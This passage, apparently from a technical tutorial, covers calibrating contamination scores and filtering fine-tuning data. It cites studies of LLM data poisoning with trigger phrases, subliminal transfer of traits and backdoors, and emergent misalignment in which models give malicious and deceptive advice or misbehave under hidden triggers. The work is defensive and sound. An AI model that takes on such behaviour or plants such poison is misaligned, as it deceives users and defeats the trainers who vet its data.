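The score of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated over all customers, even though it is wrong for each one. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states more generally that Bayesian inference is usually calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

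This provider could do better by giving ε a prior and updating it on each file, since the phrase opens 2.4 percent of responses in one kind of file and 5.2 percent in the other. That works only because the provider knows how often each source uses the phrase. The average ε can also go out of date. If attackers learn that the provider's checks are weak and every new file has ε = 0.09, 65 percent of the examples scored 0.50 will be contaminated.

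### When the model is wrong

A wrong model can produce bad probabilities even if its inputs are correct. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) studies labels from several language models acting as judges. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that judges err independently, but language models often share training data and make the same mistakes. The paper describes a case in which the independence assumption leads to near-certainty about the wrong label, even though the calculation uses each judge's true accuracy.

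In a simpler example, five judges are copies of one model and always agree. Each is right 80 percent of the time. A sixth, independent judge is right 90 percent of the time. The five choose response A and the sixth chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the independence formula gives odds of 4⁵/9 in favour of A, a probability of 0.991. But the five copies provide only as much evidence as one judge, so the correct odds are 4/9, a probability of 0.31.

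The model's own uncertainty doesn't expose this kind of error. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the uncertainty of the Dawid-Skene posterior to find risky verdicts, but warns that a posterior can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

### What simulation-based calibration checks

The premise of exact computation is the easiest to test. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, propose repeating these steps many times:

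1. Draw a set of parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those parameters.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the simulated data to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true parameter.

If the algorithm is exact, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. If it isn't, a histogram of the counts shows what has gone wrong. A hump in the middle means the computed posteriors are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. The trainer can check trust scores more directly by plotting a reliability diagram, because the simulation records which examples it contaminated.

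Simulation-based calibration would probably have helped with the Darwin data, where the published contamination probabilities don't match the published prior. The suspected causes are coding mistakes and inaccurate sampling, and the test can detect both. It can't be applied to the Bayesian Data Scheduler, because the test draws parameters from the prior, and a flat prior with infinite total probability can't be sampled.

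Talts and colleagues stress that the method checks only the computation, not whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth. The simulated data come from the model, so the model always describes them correctly. The independence formula for the six judges would pass, because the simulated judges would be independent. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds "checking" to the name because the procedure measures departures from calibration but does not correct them.

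An algorithm can also pass this check on typical simulated files but fail on the real one. The Gibbs sampler, for example, worked on ordinary data but missed all ten outliers in the set designed to produce masking. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a version of simulation-based calibration that tests whether the computation works given the observed data.

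### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling a method's scores accurate can mean that it estimates ε correctly, that it ranks examples correctly, or that each example's probability is correct. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For instance, RE-PO's estimates of annotator reliability closely followed the true values, but this supports only the claim about ε.

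A file can satisfy the claims about ε and ranking and still have the wrong probability for every example. Suppose a method sorts 1,000 examples, 50 of them contaminated, into three groups:

| Examples in group | Contamination probability assigned | Contaminants expected from the scores | Actual contaminants | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 38 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.05 | 8 | 16 | 0.10 |
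| 800 | 0.005 | 4 | 14 | 0.0175 |

The scores imply 50 contaminants, so the estimate of ε is exactly right. The groups are also in the right order. However, a provider who deleted the top group would expect to lose 2 clean examples but would actually lose 20, and the bottom group would hold more than three times as many contaminants as expected. The Brier score is 0.0468, barely better than the 0.0475 from giving every example the same score. Correct probabilities for the same three groups would lower it to 0.0382.

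This kind of overconfidence can arise when a model counts the same evidence twice, as with the five identical judges. If the model counts one feature of a response as two, a likelihood ratio of 19 becomes 361. With ε = 0.05, the contamination probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

### A calibrated estimate of the contamination fraction

Perini, Bürkner and Klami's study of 22 anomaly-detection datasets is a good test of the claim about ε. Their method estimates a posterior distribution for ε. It groups observations by their scores from ten anomaly detectors, using a Dirichlet process mixture, and ranks the groups from most to least anomalous, favouring groups whose scores are high and consistent. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it then estimates the probability that exactly the top k groups are anomalies. For each k, it adds up the shares of the data in those groups, and it weights the results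 by their probabilities to get the posterior for ε. By default, the user assigns a prior probability of 0.01 to there being no anomalies and 0.01 to more than 15 percent of the data being anomalies.

Perini and colleagues tested calibration by checking how often the true ε fell inside posterior intervals of different widths. A 50 percent interval should contain it for half of the datasets. The observed frequencies were within 5 percentage points of the correct ones in more than 76 percent of cases and never more than 10 points away. Calibration was worse with fewer detectors but still fairly good with five.

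This result is encouraging for such a hard problem, but 22 datasets are too few to detect small calibration errors reliably. Even for a perfectly calibrated method, the share of datasets inside a 50 percent interval has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a method whose 50 percent intervals contained the truth 60 percent of the time could easily have passed. The results were also poor on two datasets, Arrhythmia and Shuttle, where the posterior had assigned little probability to values near the true ε.

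The study doesn't test the probability that any particular observation is an anomaly. It contains evidence that a correct ε can't make up for a bad ranking. In a quarter of cases, labelling anomalies with the estimated ε worked better than with the true one, because the detectors had ranked some observations in the wrong order.

### Evidence about individual examples

Researchers have published few tests of whether scores for individual examples are calibrated, and apparently none for preference labels or fine-tuning examples. The closest recent evidence, from image classification, is not reassuring.

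In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) examined methods such as *DivideMix*, which use an example's loss to compute the probability that its label is clean. They used CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs with human labels, about 40 percent of which are wrong. Among the images with high clean probabilities, the network's prediction matched the recorded label 99.7 percent of the time but was correct only 74.7 percent of the time. About a quarter of the labels rated as probably clean must therefore have been wrong, most likely because the network had already learned the annotators' mistakes.

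In a separate test with random label errors, Fan and Li compared images that had similar loss-based probabilities. Labels were more often correct when an image's relations to other images stayed stable from the network's early layers to its later ones. The loss-based probability could therefore be right on average but too low for stable images and too high for unstable ones. Fan and Li's method also uses this stability, and it improved the accuracy of existing methods by about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points on average. They did not report whether the method's scores were calibrated.

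*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the classifier that a detector relies on, rather than the detector's scores. Uncalibrated classifiers tend to be underconfident about rare classes, so detectors score those labels as less trustworthy than they are. The paper's toy dataset has 100 points, 10 of them from the rare class, with five labels flipped in each class. The ten least trusted points all came from the rare class before calibration, but included both classes afterward.

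On 19 text and tabular datasets, calibration removed this bias and significantly improved all four detectors tested. Chibane and colleagues judged success by the test loss of a classifier trained on the filtered data, so the results don't show whether the scores are calibrated. Some detectors average margins that can be negative, so the question doesn't apply to their scores.

Calibrating the classifier isn't enough to calibrate a trust score. The classifier's confidence is its estimate of how probable a label is given the example, before taking into account that an annotator chose that label. If the classifier gives a recorded preference a probability of 0.2 and the annotator is right 90 percent of the time, the trust score is 0.69.

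### Repairing scores with an audit

A trainer who can check examples by hand can correct the scores directly. The trainer labels a random sample as clean or contaminated, then fits a curve that converts the original scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling uses a curve with two parameters:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

Here b shifts all the scores up or down, and a < 1 makes them less extreme. With a = 1, the formula is the correction for a wrong ε. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data.

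For the three groups in the earlier example, Platt scaling fitted to the whole file would change the scores from 0.95, 0.05 and 0.005 to about 0.54, 0.07 and 0.02. Isotonic regression would give the actual shares of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.0175. Neither method can fix a bad ranking, because both keep the original order, though isotonic regression may create ties.

Dawid also warned that recalibrated forecasts can look right overall and still be wrong within subgroups. If a detector is too suspicious of slang and too trusting of formal prose, a single recalibration curve for all examples won't correct either error. The trainer would need to audit the two groups separately.

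### Audits when contamination is rare

Chibane and colleagues found that calibration started to help with a few dozen checked examples, and that the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. But in most of their datasets, more than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A random audit finds far fewer contaminants when contamination is rare. With ε = 0.01, checking 1,000 random examples turns up about 10 contaminants on average, and anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising.

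Suppose a file of 100,000 examples has 1,000 contaminants, which the scores concentrate near the top. The trainer can check 1,000 examples at random or use a stratified audit, which takes a chosen number from each score band:

| Score band | Examples | Contaminants | Random audit: checked | Found | Stratified audit: checked | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 600 | 10 | 6 | 400 | 240 |
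| Middle | 9,000 | 270 | 90 | 2.7 | 300 | 9 |
| Low | 90,000 | 130 | 900 | 1.3 | 300 | 0.4 |

The random audit checks only 10 high-scoring examples, so its estimate of their contaminated share, 0.60, has a standard error of about 0.15. The stratified audit reduces that error to about 0.02 for the same amount of work.

About 25 percent of the examples in the stratified audit are contaminated, but this is not the rate for the whole file. To estimate that rate, the trainer weights each checked example by the number of examples it represents. A high-scoring example counts for 1,000/400 = 2.5, a middle one for 30 and a low one for 300. The estimate of ε is the total weight of the contaminants divided by 100,000. Its standard error is about 0.002, compared with 0.003 for the random audit. Platt scaling should use the same weights, because otherwise the heavily sampled high scores will have too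 much influence on the curve. The contaminated share within a single narrow score band can be estimated without weights.

The low band remains a problem because each contaminant found there adds 300 to the estimated total. Even if none of 300 checked items is a contaminant, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which would mean 900 undetected contaminants.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most when contamination is rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of contaminants and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean examples. In a random audit of 1,000 with ε = 0.01, the reviewer would flag about 9 contaminants and 20 clean examples, for an apparent rate of 2.9 percent. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

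(0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

The trainer can also apply the same correction to each reviewer's labels separately and average the results. But the correction requires accurate error rates. If the true false-alarm rate is 3 percent and the trainer believes it is 2 percent, the estimate of ε roughly doubles.

*LWCal* (2026) tests a recalibration method designed for unreliable labels. The method did better than the alternatives when 10 to 30 percent of the checking labels were wrong. At 40 percent, the original scores did best on one of the two main measures. The paper recommends collecting cleaner labels in that case instead.

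### The local false discovery rate

Some statistical methods offer guarantees about frequencies without a prior on ε. Bradley Efron's local false discovery rate comes from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once and most show no effect. In the terms used here, the genes with no effect are the clean source, and the local false discovery rate is

(1 − ε) f(y)/m(y)

where m is the mixture likelihood. This is exactly a trust score, but the method estimates m directly from a histogram of all the data, so it doesn't need a separate model of g.

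*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) gives an example with 6,033 genes from a prostate cancer study. Each gene has a z-value measuring how much its activity differs between patients and healthy men. Seventeen genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, a range expected to contain about 2.7 genes with no true difference. The estimated chance that any one of the 17 has no true difference is therefore 2.7/17, or 0.16. A smooth curve fitted to the whole histogram of z-values gives 0.24.

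The method's accuracy depends on the choice of f. In theory, the z-values of genes with no effect follow a standard normal distribution, but in practice their spread can differ. Efron estimates the spread from the centre of the histogram, assuming that nearly all the values there come from such genes. This reduced the number of discoveries from 107 to 0 in a breast cancer study and raised it from 22 to 180 in an HIV study. A provider has no theoretical distribution for good customer service replies, so its choice of f would be much less certain.

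*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) removes the prior from the definition. It treats each example's status, clean or contaminated, as fixed and replaces ε with the actual contaminated share of the file. The paper proves that the resulting rate is calibrated without assuming a population of files. The proof applies to the true rate, which a trainer has to estimate. The estimates were also close to calibrated in the paper's simulation of 3,000 measurements, 5 percent of them from a shifted source.

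The q-value, a more common measure, estimates the clean share among all examples at least as extreme as a given one. That group includes much more suspicious examples, so the q-value makes a borderline example look worse than it is and is not a trust score. In the same simulation, an example with a q-value of 0.25 had about a 0.50 chance of being clean.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from a trusted reference set and make no assumptions about the shapes of f and g. The trainer uses part of the set to build any scoring function that gives low values to unusual examples, and keeps the other n examples for comparison. The p-value of a new example is

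(1 + number of comparison examples that score no higher)/(n + 1)

If the new example is clean, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so low p-values are rare. This holds even if the scoring function is poor, although it will then miss most contaminants.

The trainer can then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which chooses a cut-off that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean examples among those flagged. The guarantees of the different methods compare as follows:

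| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian contamination probability | Calibration on average over files | Correct model, matching prior, exact computation |
| True local false discovery rate | Calibration for the file's own mix of examples | Continuous measurements; f, ε and m known exactly |
| Estimated local false discovery rate | Approximate calibration in large files | Correct f, good estimates of ε and m, weak dependence between examples |
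| Conformal p-value | A clean example gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t | Clean examples and the reference set are independent draws from the same f |
| Conformal p-values with Benjamini-Hochberg at level α | A false discovery rate of at most (1 − ε)α | The same, with a continuous score |

The conformal guarantees hold on average over possible reference sets, but a provider has only one. With a reference set of 100 examples, a cut-off meant to flag 10 percent of clean examples can flag more than 15 percent if the set is unrepresentative by chance. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for at least 90 percent of reference sets. With 1,000 reference examples, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

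If the reference set is small, the test may also flag nothing. With 100 reference examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. In a file of 1,000 examples, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level 0.1 would flag examples with that p-value only if there were at least 100 of them. A file with 50 contaminants would therefore usually produce no flags, even if the scoring function separated them perfectly. With 1,000 reference examples, the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/1,001, and 10 examples with that value would be enough.

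Even a valid p-value isn't the probability that an example is clean. Suppose a test flags every example with a p-value of 0.02 or less and catches 38 percent of the contaminants, the same rates as for the eager phrase. Half of the flagged examples are then clean if ε = 0.05, and all of them are clean if the file has no contamination.

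## What a score means and how to act on it

Suppose a training example has a contamination probability of 0.95, and the provider concludes that the model should not train on it. That conclusion needs three further premises:

1. The example looks unlike the clean data because it came from the contaminating source, and not because the provider's picture of the clean data is incomplete.
2. Data from the contaminating source does harm.
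3. Removing the example costs less, on average, than keeping it.

### Rare but correct data

Correct data can be rare, as with replies in a minority dialect, answers on specialist topics and unusual but valid solutions. Suppose 3 percent of a customer's good replies are in a dialect, and so are 3 percent of the contaminants. The dialect is then no evidence either way, and with ε = 0.05 a dialect reply should have a contamination probability of 0.05. But if the provider estimates f from a reference set in which only 0.1 percent of replies are in the dialect, the trust score (1 − ε)f/m is 0.95 × 0.001/0.03, or about 0.03, so every dialect reply gets a contamination probability of 0.97. In a file of 1,000 examples, the provider would delete about 28 good replies to remove one or two contaminants.

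In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, and on an equal number in mainstream white English. They used a classifier to pick out the texts in each variety. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. An older filter, the banned-word list used to build the web corpus C4, removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those classified as African American Language.

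Some of the removed text was probably junk. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 23 percent of the texts that the classifier rated most likely to be in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names.

The reference text can cause this sort of bias. According to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), many quality filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as their examples of good writing. When applied to high-school newspapers, the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 gave higher scores to those from larger, urban schools in areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. Methods without a reference set have a related problem. *FairOD* (2020) shows that outlier scores for a minority group rise as the group's share of the data shrinks, so detectors flag its members too often.

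The bias isn't inevitable. *Picket* (2020), which describes a system for cleaning tabular data, checks for it by computing the share of each group's clean examples that survive the filter. On two demographic datasets, the majority and minority shares differed by less than 0.05 for most of the attributes tested. A provider with an audited sample can run the same check and estimate f separately for any group whose share is low.

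Difficult examples with correct labels can also look suspicious, as they do under loss-based methods. According to *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), removing them can still improve the retrained model, so a provider can be right to drop an example even if it is wrong about where the example came from.

### Contaminants do unequal harm

Even an accurate score of 0.95 indicates only where an example probably came from, not how harmful it is. The replies pasted in from another bookshop were contaminants but did no damage, and harmful contaminants differ in how much harm they do.

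In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned, according to a judge model. They used gradients to estimate each example's influence, or how strongly training on it pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Removing a random 20 percent of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20 percent lowered the misalignment rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. Every example came from the same bad source, so a perfect trust score would have been 0 for all of them and would not have helped in choosing which to remove.

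In a second test, half of the examples were good advice. WildGuard, a moderation model, separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence. AUC is the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering by WildGuard.

Alarming content is also a poor guide to whether data will cause misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the content of human-written documents about villainous characters, but not after fine-tuning on the documents themselves.

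### Harmful data that looks ordinary

A score depends on what the method measures about an example, such as its words, length or loss. If those measurements have the same distribution in both sources, the likelihood ratio is 1 and every example's contamination probability stays at ε under any method. A method that gives 0.95 for such an example is either miscalibrated or has used other information. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a probability of 0.05 only to 0.059.

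Three studies from 2025 show that harmful data can come close to this, or be so rare that even strong evidence may not be enough. The first, by Cloud and colleagues, described subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. The experimenters discard anything that is not a plain list and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student often picks up the trait if it started as the same model as the teacher.

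Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent. The figure fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that the student had seen in training. The effect vanished when they updated all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports Llama 3.1 students that chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

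Non-trivial traits can also transfer, and the data need not be numerical. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task both transferred, though again the result depended on the exact set-up. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference.

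Hadley and Gultepe point out that the teacher's lists must differ somehow from an ordinary model's, or there would be nothing to learn. The likelihood ratio for a complete list is therefore not exactly 1, but it is close to 1 for anything a reader or a content filter would look at.

In the second study, on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code did not. A filter for violence or hatred would miss insecure code, but a provider who thought to run a security scanner would have a likelihood ratio well above 1. It is hard to know in advance, though, which narrow fault in the data will cause bad behavior on other subjects.

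In the third study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. With ε that small, a document needs a likelihood ratio of about 625,000 to reach a contamination probability of one half. Random gibberish would easily exceed that ratio, so this poison is easy to find, but a subtler one might not be.

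Later work qualifies the constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison depends on training progress as well as model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that resembles public discussion. A small model's preference for the promoted subject rose from 55.3 to 58.3 percent when the poison made up 0.001 percent of the training text, and to 73.9 percent when it made up 0.1 percent. Instruction tuning removed much of the shift, especially in larger models.

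### Evidence from inside the model

One response is to measure something that does differ between the sources. A persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as malice or flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a trainer can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait.

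To screen data, the trainer computes a projection difference. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, a(x, y) is the activation for prompt x with the response y in the file, and y′ is the response that the model would give unprompted by training. If the recorded response has a projection of 3.0 and the model's own response has 0.5, the difference is 2.5. The subtraction matters because a sinister question may activate the vector whatever the answer is, and training changes little where the model already answers that way.

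Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. It worked well for bad medical advice and objectionable opinions, but was less reliable when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, which resemble malice much less. They also used a simpler version, which leaves out y′, to rank a real collection of conversations. Training on the safest 5 percent gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything, and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3 out of 100.

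A projection difference isn't a probability, but a trainer who knew its distribution among clean and contaminated examples, for instance from an audit, could turn it into a likelihood ratio and use it in Bayes' rule. The main limitation of the projection difference is that someone has to name the trait first.

Gradients offer another kind of evidence, but the results are uneven. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored the 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 matched secure ones by how closely each example's gradient resembled those of harmful answers. In models that the bad training had already misaligned, the AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. A provider screening a new file has only the model from before such training, for which the AUC was 0.552 with Qwen and 0.431 with Mistral.

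For subliminal data, Hadley and Gultepe found a usable trace in the gradients when they created the teacher's bias by editing its activations, but not when they created it with a prompt. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient methods on three models. Scores for whole examples worked fairly well on one model, weakly on another and hardly at all on the third. Scores for single tokens did better, probably because a few tokens carry most of the signal and averaging over an example dilutes it. All three methods required the experimenters to know which animal they were looking for.

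### Judging a whole batch together

The basic contamination model assumes that each example is bad independently of the others, but a provider often receives a whole batch from one supplier or one teacher model. If the batch is either all sound or all bad, weak evidence from its examples adds up. Suppose the prior probability of a bad batch is 0.05 and each example contributes a log likelihood ratio of 0.01. One example raises the probability to 0.0505. A thousand examples, if they are independent once the source is known, contribute a total of 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability to 0.999.

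That calculation requires a description of g, which nobody has for an unknown trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement for subliminal learning. They take several datasets on different tasks from one teacher, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each, and record how its parameters change. The skills should vary from dataset to dataset, while the teacher's trait should shift the parameters in the same direction every time.

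The estimator multiplies the average change by the inverse of the covariance between datasets. When directions vary independently, this divides each direction's mean change by its variance. A skill with a mean of 10 and a variance of 25 gets 0.4, while a trait with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04 gets 25, so the small but consistent change receives more weight. Exaggerating the resulting direction makes the model mention the trait in answers to unrelated questions, where a person can recognise it. Subtracting the direction suppresses the trait. In experiments with seven tasks, the method recovered animal preferences without labels and had almost no effect on task performance.

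This is the strongest case so far for modelling dependence, but it has only been shown for animal preferences. The method returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, and it doesn't score individual examples. It also requires the provider to know which datasets share a teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping records of each dataset's teacher and testing the teacher itself, which avoids having to find the trait in the data.

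Pooling accumulates errors as well as evidence. If the provider's f slightly underrates a dialect, each reply from a supplier in that region might carry a spurious log likelihood ratio of 0.01. Over a thousand good replies, those errors add up to 10, and the supplier will be wrongly judged untrustworthy.

### The threshold for removal

Whether to remove an example depends on two costs. Let K be the cost of training on a contaminated example and R the cost of dropping a clean one. If the contamination probability is p, keeping the example has an expected cost of pK and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Removal is cheaper when pK > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

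p > R/(R + K)

If keeping a bad example does 99 times as much harm as dropping a good one, the provider should remove any example that scores above 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

A low threshold can have drastic results. In the file of 1,000 examples with 50 contaminants, 38 examples opened with the eager phrase and had a contamination probability of 0.50. The other 962 had a probability of 0.03. With R = 1, the total costs are:

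| Decision | Cost if K = 5 | Cost if K = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 250 | 4,950 |
| Remove the 38 examples with the phrase | 174 | 3,088 |
| Reject the whole file | 950 | 950 |

At K = 99, even the examples without the phrase are above 0.01, so rejecting the file is the cheapest choice. The same reasoning applies to harmful data that looks ordinary. If every example scores ε, the provider can only accept or reject the file as a whole. (A threshold of 0.01 also relies on scores near zero, which audits are worst at checking.)

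The penalties K and R can vary from one example to another. If a file contains only 30 replies in a dialect, losing one of them matters more than losing one of 900 ordinary replies. With K = 99, raising R from 1 to 10 for the dialect replies raises their threshold from 0.01 to 0.09.

Costs also depend on what else stays in the file. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so a single document may cost nothing or a great deal depending on how many others get through. Removal has a similar complication. Reddy and colleagues removed different shares of Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, before fine-tuning a small Llama model. They then measured how often an automated attack made the model comply with harmful requests:

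| Share removed | Attack success, language-model judge as filter (%) | Attack success, gradient filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Both filters helped at first, but removing 40 percent of the data left the model no safer than before with the gradient filter and less safe with the judge. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge had run out of harmful examples and started discarding ones that support safety. At 20 percent, the judge had removed 33 and 44 percent of two subsets that include refusals of harmful requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient filter removed about as much of both subsets and still made the model safer.

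### Removing, down-weighting or reviewing

Down-weighting looks like a sensible compromise for uncertain examples. Let w be the data weight, between 0 and 1. If harm and benefit are both proportional to w, the expected cost is

wpK + (1 − w)(1 − p)R

This is a straight line in w, so its lowest point is at one end, and no weight in between is better than both keeping and removing the example. Down-weighting is useful only if harm falls faster than the weight does. For instance, if harm were proportional to w², an example with p = 0.01, K = 99 and R = 1 should get a weight of 0.5.

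The available evidence suggests that diluting bad data mostly hides the problem from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which reduces the code's share of the average loss much as a lower weight would. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent with 90 percent insecure code and still 22.3 percent with 20 percent. The Bayesian Data Scheduler's good results with soft weights came from tests that did not look for such hidden triggers.

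Another compromise is to remove only part of an example. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored each token in a set of bad medical advice by how much misaligned fine-tuning had raised its probability, then left the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss. Misaligned answers became 23 times rarer in Llama and 36 times rarer in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens had no effect. This method keeps most of the text but requires a model that fine-tuning has already misaligned.

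Human review costs H per example. If the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when H is less than both pK, the expected cost of keeping the example, and (1 − p)R, the expected cost of removing it. With K = 99, R = 1 and H = 0.5, the provider should keep examples with p below about 0.005, review those between 0.005 and 0.5, and remove the rest. Reviewing the whole file of 1,000 examples would cost 500, compared with 950 for rejecting it.

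Review is pointless if the reviewer has only the information the filter already used. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a list of numbers that the model that generated it had a preference for wolves, so the contamination probability is still ε after the review and the provider has spent H for nothing.

### Explaining a score

A reviewer who has to confirm or overrule a score will want to know where it came from. On the log-odds scale, a score splits into the prior and one term for each piece of evidence. Suppose a response opens with the eager phrase, concerns weapons, carries no safety warning, and comes from a customer whose earlier files were clean:

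| Item | Odds or likelihood ratio | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, ε = 0.05 | 1/19 | −2.94 |
| Eager phrase | 19 | +2.94 |
| Weapons as the topic | 9.5 | +2.25 |
| No safety warning | 8 | +2.08 |
| Clean earlier files | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Total | 19 | +2.94 |

Odds of 19 correspond to a contamination probability of 0.95. The reviewer can now dispute a single line. If the customer sells hunting equipment, weapons are an ordinary topic, so the likelihood ratio for weapons should be about 1. With that correction, the odds fall to 2 and the probability to 0.67. Splitting the score would also expose the mistake about dialect, because the dialect would appear as a large positive term.

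The sum is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each source. Responses that open eagerly probably tend to omit warnings too. Suppose the phrase and the missing warning together have a likelihood ratio of 38, instead of 19 × 8 = 152. The probability then falls from 0.95 to 0.83. The division of credit also now depends on which is counted first. If the phrase is first, it gets a factor of 19 and the missing warning gets 2. If the missing warning is first, it gets 8 and the phrase gets 4.75. An explanation that shows only one order makes the division look more definite than it is.

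Some features help identify an example's source only when they are considered together. Suppose that in both sources 10 percent of the prompts are dangerous and 10 percent of the responses are refusals. In the clean source, all the refusals are responses to dangerous prompts, while in the contaminating source they are all responses to harmless ones. Each feature alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it contributes nothing to the split. Together they identify the source of every example that has a dangerous prompt or a refusal.

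A score that averages over several explanations of the data also has no single breakdown by piece of evidence. In Darwin's plant data, the value −67 had a contamination probability of 0.20 under one fit and 0.998 under another. A score between the two would reflect uncertainty about which fit is right, and listing the evidence under only one fit would hide that uncertainty.

Even a correct split of the score only explains why the model suspects an example, which may have little to do with why training on it is harmful. Medical vocabulary would be good evidence that an example came from a file of bad medical advice. Yet Masud and Parvez found that in Llama the highest-scoring tokens included fewer medical terms than expected and more expressions of unwarranted certainty. If a reviewer deleted the medical terms because they contributed most to the score, training on the remaining text would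 probably still do most of the damage.
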